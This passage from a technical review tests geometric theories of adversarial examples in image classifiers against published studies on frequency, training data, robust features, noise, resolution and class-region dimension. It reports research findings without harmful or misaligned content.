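| Flattest | 1% | 40% to 80% |

Attacks clearly avoid the widest directions, but it is less clear that they concentrate on the flattest ones, because there are so many of those. On CIFAR-10, roughly 650 components hold 99% of the variance, so the flattest group contains about 2,400 of the 3,072. A perturbation in a random direction would lie nearly 80% in that group and less than 1% in the widest. The attacks were no more concentrated in the flattest group than random noise would be. Per component, the middle group contributed the most.

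This weakens one explanation from the theory of flat classes, that the networks are fragile only because training never corrected their random initial weights. If that were true, they should be at least as vulnerable along the flattest directions as along the middle ones. The networks seem instead to have learned to respond to directions of moderate variance.

Mouton's work also supports a consequence of boundary tilting. A tilted boundary can pass close to the images without affecting test accuracy, so the distance to the boundary should be a poor guide to accuracy. He tested this on a public benchmark that scores, from 0 to 100, how well a measurement of a trained network predicts its test accuracy. The ordinary distance to the boundary scored 5.7 on average. The distance within the few widest components averaged 28.1, which was better than distances measured inside the networks. Changes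 confined to those components were also easy to see, because they blacked out parts of a picture or changed its colours.

### Low and high frequencies

Photographs vary much more in their low frequencies (coarse patterns) than in their high frequencies (fine detail), so studies of frequency test the same prediction. These studies also cover ImageNet and adversarially trained networks.

On CIFAR-10, the results agree with the flat Gaussian model. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that perturbations against an ordinary network were spread evenly over all frequencies, so they contained far more fine detail than photographs. Perturbations against an adversarially trained network had about the same mix of frequencies as natural images. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) likewise found mainly low frequencies in attacks on an adversarially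 trained ResNet-20. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) restricted the attacker to one frequency at a time and found that high frequencies worked best against the ordinary network and low frequencies against the adversarially trained one.

The two-coordinate example with informative B shows why the model predicts this reversal. With the most accurate weights, (1, 500), an attacker starting at a class mean needs to shift the input by only 0.052 along the flat direction B, but by 26 along the wide direction A. Robust training against shifts of 0.1 gives the weights (1, 0.58), which raise the shift needed along B to 1.8 and lower the shift needed along A to 1.03.

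ImageNet does not fit this pattern. Maiya and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and that adversarial training only concentrated this sensitivity further. The difference between datasets persisted across network architectures and image sizes. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the smallest change that fools a network within each frequency band. On MNIST and ImageNet, small low-frequency changes could fool the networks, but high-frequency changes had to be large. On CIFAR-10, the distances were nearly the same in every band. Ordinary ImageNet networks are hardest to fool at the highest frequencies, which are among the flattest directions, contrary to what a simple tilt along flat directions would produce.

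Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the differences to where each dataset keeps the information that separates its classes. They tested this in several ways:

- They swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet the sensitive band moved with the information, although not as an exact mirror image, so the pattern was not simply a property of the architecture.
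- They trained a network on artificial data in which one of 100 directions determined the label and the others contained noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 within the other 99.
- They removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The new network became insensitive to high frequencies and still classified 89.7% of the test images correctly.

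The last test concerns perfectly flat directions, since the filtered images do not vary along the missing frequencies. Melamed and colleagues proved that simple networks stay sensitive to such directions. The network in this test was convolutional and much deeper, which may be why the theorem did not carry over. An experiment by Maiya and colleagues also fits the explanation based on information. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny-ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet, so finer detail contains most of the information needed to classify CIFAR-10 images.

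The results of adversarial training on ImageNet agreed with the model in one respect. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the training increased the distance to the decision boundary most at high frequencies, although the distance there was already much larger than the perturbations used in training.

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) did not find that the pattern depends on the dataset. It split images into frequency bands with wavelets (short, localised waves) and compared each band before and after an attack. The same intermediate bands changed most across ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, four networks and two attacks. However, the comparison used cosine similarity, which falls further when a band has little content to begin with. All photographs have similar spectra, so this measure could give similar results across datasets even if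 the networks' sensitivities differ.

### Robustness and the amount of training data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning takes more examples than ordinary learning when the classes are round Gaussians, and looked for the same gap in images. They trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with and without adversarial training, and recorded the best accuracy at each training-set size. On all three datasets, networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on clean images. The gap was clearest on SVHN because it has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy there stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

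CIFAR-10 was too small for either curve to level off. A wide residual network learned to classify nearly all the training images correctly under attack at 8/255, but only 47% of the test images, compared with 87% when they were not attacked. This was the best published robust accuracy in 2018, and much better networks have appeared since. The network could resist attacks on images it had seen, so its failure was one of generalisation, as in the Gaussian model.

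A later experiment supports the prediction more directly. In *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021), Yu, Yang and colleagues added unlabelled images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the network's loss fell on both clean and attacked test images.

More data without adversarial training does much less. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image classifiers whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often an altered picture fooled a classifier that had labelled the original correctly. Their fitted curve is

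success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images),

in percent. By this formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the attackers' success rate from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in the number of model parameters lowers it by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for a tenfold increase in data. The two effects are hard to separate because the larger models tended to have larger training sets.

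The choice of training images also mattered. The largest DINOv2 model, which learned without labels from carefully selected images, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models came close to that rate, but they were trained on about 155 times as many images.

The attacks in this study were geometric patterns laid over the picture, pasted objects, blur and other corruptions, and changes of artistic style. They had no limit on the size of the change, and the attacker did not use the model's gradients. The study therefore does not test the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, which concerns small changes to every pixel. Kindermans and Staats's study of curve drawings comes closer. In it, a network trained on 66 million images without attacks or noise was still easy to fool with tiny changes.

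### Features that are predictive but fragile

A network in the two-coordinate example can be fragile because it uses an informative B or because it has a needless tilt along an uninformative B. Ilyas and colleagues designed an experiment that can distinguish these cases in real images.

In one experiment, researchers took each training image, chose a target class, and changed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "ship", which would look like a mislabelling to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

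If B is uninformative, the attacks push it up for one target class and down for the other, so the new network learns to rely on B. It then does no better than chance on natural images, where B is unrelated to the class. If B is informative, the attacks push it towards the values that the target class really has, and the new network does well on natural images.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class in two ways. In one version of the experiment, they picked it at random, so the visible content of a picture was almost unrelated to its new label. In the other, the target depended on the original class, so that every dog, for example, was relabelled as a ship. The visible content was then misleading, since a network that learned to recognise dogs would classify every dog in the test set as a ship.

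| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, targets fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new networks learned something true about the classes from changes that people can hardly see. Adversarial examples therefore cannot all be meaningless defects of one network.

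In a second experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features. They started with an adversarially trained network and a training image, then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the training image. The adjusted image keeps mainly the features that the robust network uses. A new network trained in the ordinary way on such images had good clean accuracy and substantial robustness on the original test set. When they used an ordinary network in place of the robust one to make the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Different architectures gave the same results, so the procedure was not merely copying the first network's weights.

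Similar features could also explain why attacks made for one network fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images with class-dependent targets. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

Ilyas and colleagues report two objections from Gabriel Goh. He showed that when the targets are random, the altered images still contain a faint trace of robust features that matches the new labels, and that a network can get a little accuracy from this trace. This objection does not affect the version with class-dependent targets, where robust features point to the wrong class. Goh also pointed out that a feature can meet the formal definition of "useful but not robust" by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues accept this as a gap in their definitions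 but argue that networks could not have learned from such mixtures in their experiments.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer between networks and could not be used to train a good classifier. These perturbations are defects in the sense of uninformative B, so the two kinds of fragility coexist. Ilyas and colleagues say that their results do not rule out other causes. Their results also do not show that the fragile features are Gaussian or lie along principal components, since their definition allows a feature to be any function of the image.

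### Errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error

The next prediction concerns Gaussian noise around a single image, not a Gaussian model of a class. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network's errors on noisy copies of an image can be used to estimate how close the nearest adversarial example is.

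Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance d. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value also has standard deviation σ along the line perpendicular to the boundary. It therefore crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−d/σ). If μ is the share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies, then

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. In a CIFAR-10 image, noise of this strength has a typical length of 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. The arithmetic is the same as for a round Gaussian class, but here the researchers add the Gaussian noise themselves, so they only have to assume that the boundary is flat, not that the class has a particular shape.

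Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used a gradient-based attack to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to the formula's predictions, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

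The plotted values are medians over groups of 50 images, and individual images can differ from them. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the class "miniature poodle", and the attack reached that class at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

A related result holds for any network, even one whose decision boundary is not flat. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate on the noisy copies and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this limit. The bound applies to noisy copies, so it does not by itself show that the clean image is near an error.

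MNIST was an exception, because adversarial training there made a network more robust to small changes without improving its accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues explain that this network violates the assumption of a flat boundary. Schmidt and colleagues cite earlier evidence that adversarially trained MNIST networks learn to threshold pixels, which would violate that assumption.

### Networks that resist noise but not attacks

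Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, started from a seemingly opposite observation, that networks often withstand random noise much larger than the attacks that fool them. They trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart on three small datasets and used existing networks for ImageNet. For each image on which an attack fooled a network, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the attack's length. The last three columns show the share of these images on which at least one random perturbation caused an error.

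| Test images | Fooled by an attack | Noise up to 2 times | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST pairs | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic sign pairs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |

Their explanation is also geometric. In many dimensions, a random perturbation is almost entirely parallel to a nearby flat boundary. They prove that the chance of crossing the boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions when the length of the perturbation is a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary. This result concerns one image and one boundary, but a later version holds for arbitrary data distributions, so the argument does not require the classes to be Gaussian.

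The two studies' results are consistent because they use noise of different lengths. In Ford and colleagues' example, the noise is 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary, and 1% of noisy copies cross it. When the noise is only ten times as long as that distance and there are 3,072 coordinates, a flat boundary is 5.5 standard deviations away, and the probability of crossing it is about one in 70 million.

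At that rate, 2,000 random perturbations would almost never produce an error, yet they produced one on 40.6% of the CIFAR-10 images. The errors must therefore be closer or more numerous than a single flat boundary at the measured distance allows. Part of the reason may be that Sutton and colleagues measured the distance along a single direction for each image. If the nearest error were about 0.6 times as far away, a flat boundary would give roughly the observed figure. Curved boundaries, or several boundaries near the same image, could also contribute.

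Ford and colleagues recommend testing defences with noise, because every failed defence they examined also failed to improve accuracy in noise. Sutton and colleagues warn, however, that a network can pass a test with random noise and still have adversarial examples very close to its images. Both positions are reasonable, since poor accuracy in noise is evidence against a defence, but good accuracy in moderate noise is only weak evidence for it.

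The papers also disagree about whether training on noise improves robustness. Ford and colleagues found that it helped moderately, while Sutton and colleagues found little benefit on CIFAR-10 and a large drop in accuracy. Overfitting may explain some of the difficulty. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of standard deviation 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Training on noise worked much better for Kindermans and Staats, who had 66 million images.

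Another result from Ford and colleagues fits the flat Gaussian model. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted noise and blur better than an ordinary network, but did much worse on images with fog or altered contrast. On the most severe contrast changes it scored 55.3%, against 85.7% for the ordinary network. Fog and contrast alter an image mostly along wide directions, and in the two-coordinate example robust training makes a classifier more sensitive to changes along those directions.

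### Training curves

The last test concerns how errors change as the attacker used in training becomes stronger. Yu and colleagues trained networks on different halves of a dataset and split their error on clean test images into two parts. Variance measures how much the predictions depend on which training images the network saw. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many such networks. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten classes of ImageNet, they found the same four patterns:

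1. Bias rises steadily with the training budget ε.
2. Variance first rises and then falls.
3. Variance peaks near the budget at which the network can no longer classify all its training images correctly under attack.
4. Bias is the larger part of the error.

They then checked which simple models reproduce these patterns. A linear classifier, trained against ℓ2 attacks on 100 examples from two round Gaussians in 100 dimensions, reproduced the second, third and fourth patterns. It reproduced the first only roughly, because bias fell slightly before it rose. The model of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones, gave the same result. Most of this behaviour therefore does not require a neural network.

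High dimension, however, is necessary for all four patterns to appear. Explanations of adversarial training often use a drawing of points in a plane, each surrounded by a small box that the boundary must avoid. Yu and colleagues trained a network on such data and found that variance kept rising with the perturbation budget, because each new sample of points produced a different jagged boundary. All four patterns appeared when the same kind of data had ten or more dimensions.

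The test can reject low-dimensional models, but it does not favour the Gaussian over other simple shapes. The points in the box example are spread evenly over a cube rather than in a Gaussian cloud, and in high dimension they match the networks' curves slightly better than the Gaussian model does.

At extreme training budgets, real networks behave differently from the Gaussian model. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) studies two round Gaussians whose means are +μ and −μ in every coordinate. If the attacker can change each coordinate by more than μ, the training data look mislabelled, because the attacker can move each class past the midpoint to the other side. A linear classifier can still learn to classify correctly.

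This happens because gradient descent updates positive and negative weights differently. For a loss proportional to the classifier's score, the average update is proportional to μ − ε when the weight is positive and to μ + ε when it is negative. If ε is larger than μ, a positive weight falls more slowly than a negative one rises, so the weight hovers around zero but spends more time positive, which is the correct sign. With ε = 1.5μ, it is positive five sixths of the time.

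In 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation equal to μ, the classifiers reached perfect clean accuracy at budgets of up to 4μ. At 10μ, accuracy averaged between 80% and 90% for two of the loss functions Hayes tried, and swung between 0% and 100% for a third. Weights are positive less often as the budget grows. At 20μ, a weight is positive only 52.5% of the time, so whether a classifier with a single weight works would be close to a coin toss, depending on when training stops. Hayes's argument that any positive weights give the best possible accuracy holds only in one dimension. With 100 coordinates, a classifier that puts nearly all its weight on one of them has positive weights but is right only about 84% of the time.

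A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did not behave like the Gaussian example. When Hayes trained it against attacks of 127/255 or more, its clean accuracy never rose above 10%, which is chance level. This failure is unsurprising, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image almost uniformly grey. But the attacker in the Gaussian example can also erase the difference between the classes.

The contrast with the study by Yu and colleagues may arise partly because each measured something different. In their linear model, bias is part of a loss that depends on the classifier's confidence. A strong attacker drives the weights towards zero, which raises this loss even if the classifier still picks the right class. On CIFAR-10, the share of clean test images that the network gets wrong also grows with the budget. The Gaussian model can thus reproduce the shape of the networks' curves without reproducing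 their drop in clean accuracy.

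## Resolution, dimension and robustness in current classifiers

Most of the networks in these tests are several years old. The best robust classifiers now train on hundreds of millions of generated images. Their results are relevant to the theory's claims that accuracy under attack has an upper limit below 100% and that high dimension makes classifiers fragile.

### The best classifiers under attack

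RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained classifiers on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust classifier for each dataset and perturbation budget.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifier |
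|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from architecture, since the best ordinary classifiers use different designs. The adversarially trained networks average 7.6 points lower in clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. These averages include many older and weaker networks.

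The ImageNet budget of 4/255 per pixel value is half the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. But changing every coordinate by the full budget gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 6.1 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, compared with 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, so the two robust accuracies are hard to compare.

The newest classifier on the leaderboard dates from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports later results. Its largest vision transformer has a robust accuracy of 74.97% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 95.76%. Its robust accuracy is 0.3 points lower than the leader's, but its clean accuracy is 2.2 points higher.

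Their experiments suggest that a shortage of data explains more of the current shortfall than a conflict between accuracy and robustness does. A smaller transformer trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images had a clean accuracy of 77.2% and an accuracy of 56.9% under a 40-step gradient attack. When 90% of the training images came from a set of 50 million generated ones, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Transformers overfit small datasets badly, so other networks may gain less from the extra images.

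The parameter β sets the weight of robustness in the training loss. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

### A projected ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. The images came from generators of seven quality levels. They then fitted the test loss with the formula

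L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants (this β is an exponent, not the training setting). The first two terms vanish as the network and the dataset grow, so E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Both B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. After fitting the constants to four generators, the researchers found that the formula also predicted the results for two others accurately.

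The fit implied that the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy on the same budget, against 70.69% for the larger one. The best network in the study trained on 500 million images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

With unlimited training on perfect images, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

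The ceiling is an extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude, so it is much less certain than the predictions for networks of ordinary size. The fitted loss mixes performance on clean and attacked images, and the researchers had to convert it to accuracy. A second version of the formula gave a larger E (0.52 instead of 0.48). All the networks were of one type, and another type could have a different ceiling. So far, progress has been as slow as the curve suggests. The leaderboard's current best is only 1.6 points above the best network in the study.

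### Attacked images that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the ceiling reflects a fault in networks or in the test. They took the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 sorted the attacked versions into the ten classes and rated their own confidence as high or low.

The people labelled about 64% of these images correctly. If they had also labelled all of the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the projected ceiling. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

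The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one confident labeller, still identified its original class. This made 727 images, about 7% of the test set, invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. Without the invalid images, robust accuracy is 79.49% for the network and 96.46% for people.

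The human figure of 90.46% comes from only three people on one research team, so its agreement with the projected ceiling may be partly luck. It also depends on which network the attacker targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The figure does not measure how robust people are, because the perturbations were designed to fool networks.

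Even so, the result matters for any theory with a fixed budget, because most such theories treat the original label as correct for every image within the budget. At 8/255 this assumption is false for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, and on those images a classifier that agrees with people counts as wrong. The definitions of an adversarial example that nearly coincide for very small changes therefore differ at this budget.

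The invalid images also cast doubt on the estimate that unavoidable error at 8/255 is close to zero. That estimate comes from pairing images of different classes within the dataset, but an attacker can create new images, some of which look like another class.

A fixed budget also excludes many changes that do not confuse people. In a test by Zimmerli and colleagues, six people sorted pictures covered by a geometric mask into ten classes. They averaged above 93% accuracy even with the most opaque mask, which changes each pixel by far more than 8/255. The performance of several networks often fell sharply with the faintest mask.

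The invalid images explain only a minority of the network's errors. Labellers still saw the original class in the other 1,902 misclassified images, which make up 19% of the test set. The Gaussian models also predict an accuracy ceiling below 100%, but the ceiling is not evidence about the shape of the classes, because one arises whenever classes are close enough for a perturbation to move an image from one to another.

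### Attacks at four resolutions

Tanay and colleagues predicted that classifiers would be harder to defend at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the most systematic test of the effect of resolution, shrinking the pictures in VegSeed (seeds), Food-30 (dishes) and ResynthDB (AI-generated images) to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels.

They trained four architectures at each resolution. Three were convolutional networks, and the fourth was a small classifier on top of CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures paired with text. Each came in four versions: undefended, adversarially trained, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoising step. There were 64 networks per dataset and 192 in total.

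For every correctly classified image, the researchers searched for the smallest change that would fool the network. They recorded the mean squared error per coordinate that was enough to fool it on 90% of these images. For the most robust network at each resolution, this error fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB as the image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels.

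The table converts four of the results to ℓ2 length. The images have 12,288 coordinates at the smallest size and 480,000 at the largest.

| Network and dataset | Mean squared error, 64 pixels (millionths) | Mean squared error, 400 pixels (millionths) | ℓ2 length, 64 pixels | ℓ2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended, VegSeed | 1.74 | 0.173 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-50, undefended, Food-30 | 13.5 | 1.72 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
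| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, Food-30 | 316 | 56.8 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| ResNet-50, undefended, ResynthDB | 6.93 | 0.0526 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

For the CLIP network on VegSeed, the mean squared error of the perturbation fell tenfold while its ℓ2 length roughly doubled. The diagonal of the image cube, like every distance that scales with image width, grew by a factor of 6.25. The attack therefore needed a smaller perturbation per pixel and relative to the size of the space, but a larger one in absolute length.

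Two cases help interpret these numbers. If a larger image were an enlarged copy of a small one, and the perturbation needed to fool the classifier were enlarged with it, the ℓ2 length would be 6.25 times as large and the mean squared error would stay the same. If each class were a round Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation per coordinate and a fixed error rate, the isoperimetric inequality would give the same limit on the ℓ2 length at both sizes, and the mean squared error at that limit would be 39 times smaller. The first three rows lie between these cases. In the last row, the ℓ2 length itself fell, so the attack became easier by both measures.

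These perturbations are all tiny. At 400 pixels, the change that fooled the CLIP network averaged about a tenth of one step on the 255-step pixel scale. If that change were spread evenly over the image, saving it in the usual 8-bit format would erase the change.

### What the resolution results can explain

The results agree with the prediction of the flat model, in which a larger image has more flat directions along which a boundary can tilt. ResynthDB fits especially well, because the clues that identify a picture's generator are probably faint traces in the fine detail. In the two-coordinate example, these traces would correspond to an informative B coordinate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise suggest that vulnerability grows faster with resolution when a task depends on weak cues.

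But the trend has other possible explanations. The researchers resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels for the CLIP encoder. The encoder was also frozen, so its sensitivity to fine patterns came from its earlier training on other pictures. Resolution mainly changed how freely the attacker could alter the encoder's input. At 64 pixels, the attacker sets 12,288 numbers, which interpolation expands to the encoder's 150,528 inputs, so the attacker can add only coarse patterns. At 400 pixels, the attacker can also add fine ones. The tenfold drop in mean squared error may therefore reflect the encoder's weakness to fine patterns more than any change in the shape of the seed classes.

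A shortage of data could also produce the trend. VegSeed has 3,600 training images at every resolution, while the number of coordinates grows 39-fold. Even in the round Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where no direction is flat, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with dimension.

The MNIST digits that Shafahi and colleagues enlarged were easier to attack only because of how ordinary networks train, so training alone can produce such a trend. Repeating the experiment on photographs, with small pictures enlarged to 400 pixels, would show how much of the effect comes from real fine detail.

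Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues concede that their results do not show whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the properties of neural networks. The concentration theorems cannot explain it because these image classes are too localised.

### Reaching a chosen class

A targeted attack aims for a specific wrong answer, such as "pizza". On Food-30, targeted attacks required 3.56 times the mean squared error of untargeted ones at 64 pixels and 2.63 times at 400 pixels, averaged over target classes. In ℓ2 norm, the perturbations were about 1.9 and 1.6 times as large. The network's other classes are therefore, on average, fairly close to an image.

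Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If a classifier assigns a share V of the unit cube to a class, then at least half of all points in the cube lie within

√(ln(1/V) / π)

of that class's region, whatever the dimension. For a class with a thirtieth of the cube, this distance is 1.04. For a class with only a billionth of the cube, it is 2.6, compared with 22.6 between two images of random noise at CIFAR-10 size. The statement holds for points spread evenly over the cube, such as noise images. Extending it to photographs requires the bounded densities that real classes lack.

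### The dimension of a network's class regions

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all possible inputs that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they start with an image of random noise and gradually change it to raise the network's confidence in the class, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until confidence passes 90%. After many such runs, they estimate the dimension of the resulting set of images with the same two measures they used for natural images.

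For an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio of a class region was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs of a class. The nearest-neighbour estimate of the dimension was at least 500, compared with about 20 for the photographs. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528. The figures were similar for CLIP, both for the description "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. The images in these regions look like noise to people.

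Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. More robust networks had class regions of lower dimension that lay farther from random noise. The squared distance from noise was close to zero for the regions of highest dimension and about 600 for those of lowest dimension. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern.

Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the regions for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some of the sampled images looked recognisably like those animals. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and none of the samples were recognisable. However, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* treats low dimension as a likely prerequisite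 for robustness, not as a guarantee of human-like vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared 21 robust ImageNet classifiers with human categorisation and concluded that robust classifiers do not necessarily categorise images as humans do.

### Why a large region would be close to everything

Salvatore and colleagues explain the link between dimension and fragility with a simplified model. The class region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random noise image to the ellipsoid is approximately

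(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

The formula follows from the difference between two random points in the cube, the noise image and the ellipsoid's centre. This difference has variance 1/6 in each coordinate. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness, the perturbation must cover the whole difference, which adds (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the image starts about √(d/6) from the centre and has to move only to the surface, at a distance of about R.

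Salvatore and colleagues chose semi-axes between 6 and 30 to match the estimated volume of an ordinary network's class region. With these semi-axes and D = 3,072, R is 19.3. With ten dimensions, the expected squared distance is 510, about the same as between two noise images. With all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives 11. The paper's simulation gives a higher value, about 50, because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a ball and ignores its short axes. Either way, the distance falls sharply as the dimension rises.

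This conclusion also depends on the size of the ellipsoid. If all 3,072 semi-axes have length 1, the squared distance is 468, almost as large as for the ten-dimensional ellipsoid. A region can extend in every direction and still be far from most images. The participation ratio does not reflect this difference in size, because it stays the same when a cloud of points shrinks evenly.

### How the samples affect the estimate

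The measured dimensions also depend on how the samples are made. A published critique repeated the sampling starting from images of a uniform colour instead of noise, and found a participation ratio of about 3 and a nearest-neighbour dimension of about 13.

A simple explanation for both results is that an ordinary network needs only a small change to an image to become confident, so the search stops close to where it began and the samples keep the dimension of the starting images. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, while uniform colours vary in only three (red, green and blue). The spectrum that Salvatore and colleagues report supports this explanation. For ordinary networks, the eigenvalues cluster around 0.1, close to the variance of untouched noise, which is 1/12 (about 0.083) in every direction.

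The search has to go farther for a robust network, so the samples depend less on the starting noise. The correlation between dimension and robust accuracy may therefore largely repeat the correlation between distance and robust accuracy. Distance is more direct evidence because it doesn't require estimating dimension.

Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. The 90% threshold therefore excludes most real photographs of the class from a robust network's region, and part of the region's smaller size may come from the network's lower confidence.

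The critique also objects to the comparison with people, because a set of photographs can have a lower dimension than the set of all images that people would recognise. A photograph of a cat with faint noise in every pixel still looks like a cat, so the set of images that people call cats extends in all 3,072 directions. By adding noise to recognisable images, the critique raised both estimates for human vision to about 250, roughly the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

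### Flat classes and regions that are not flat

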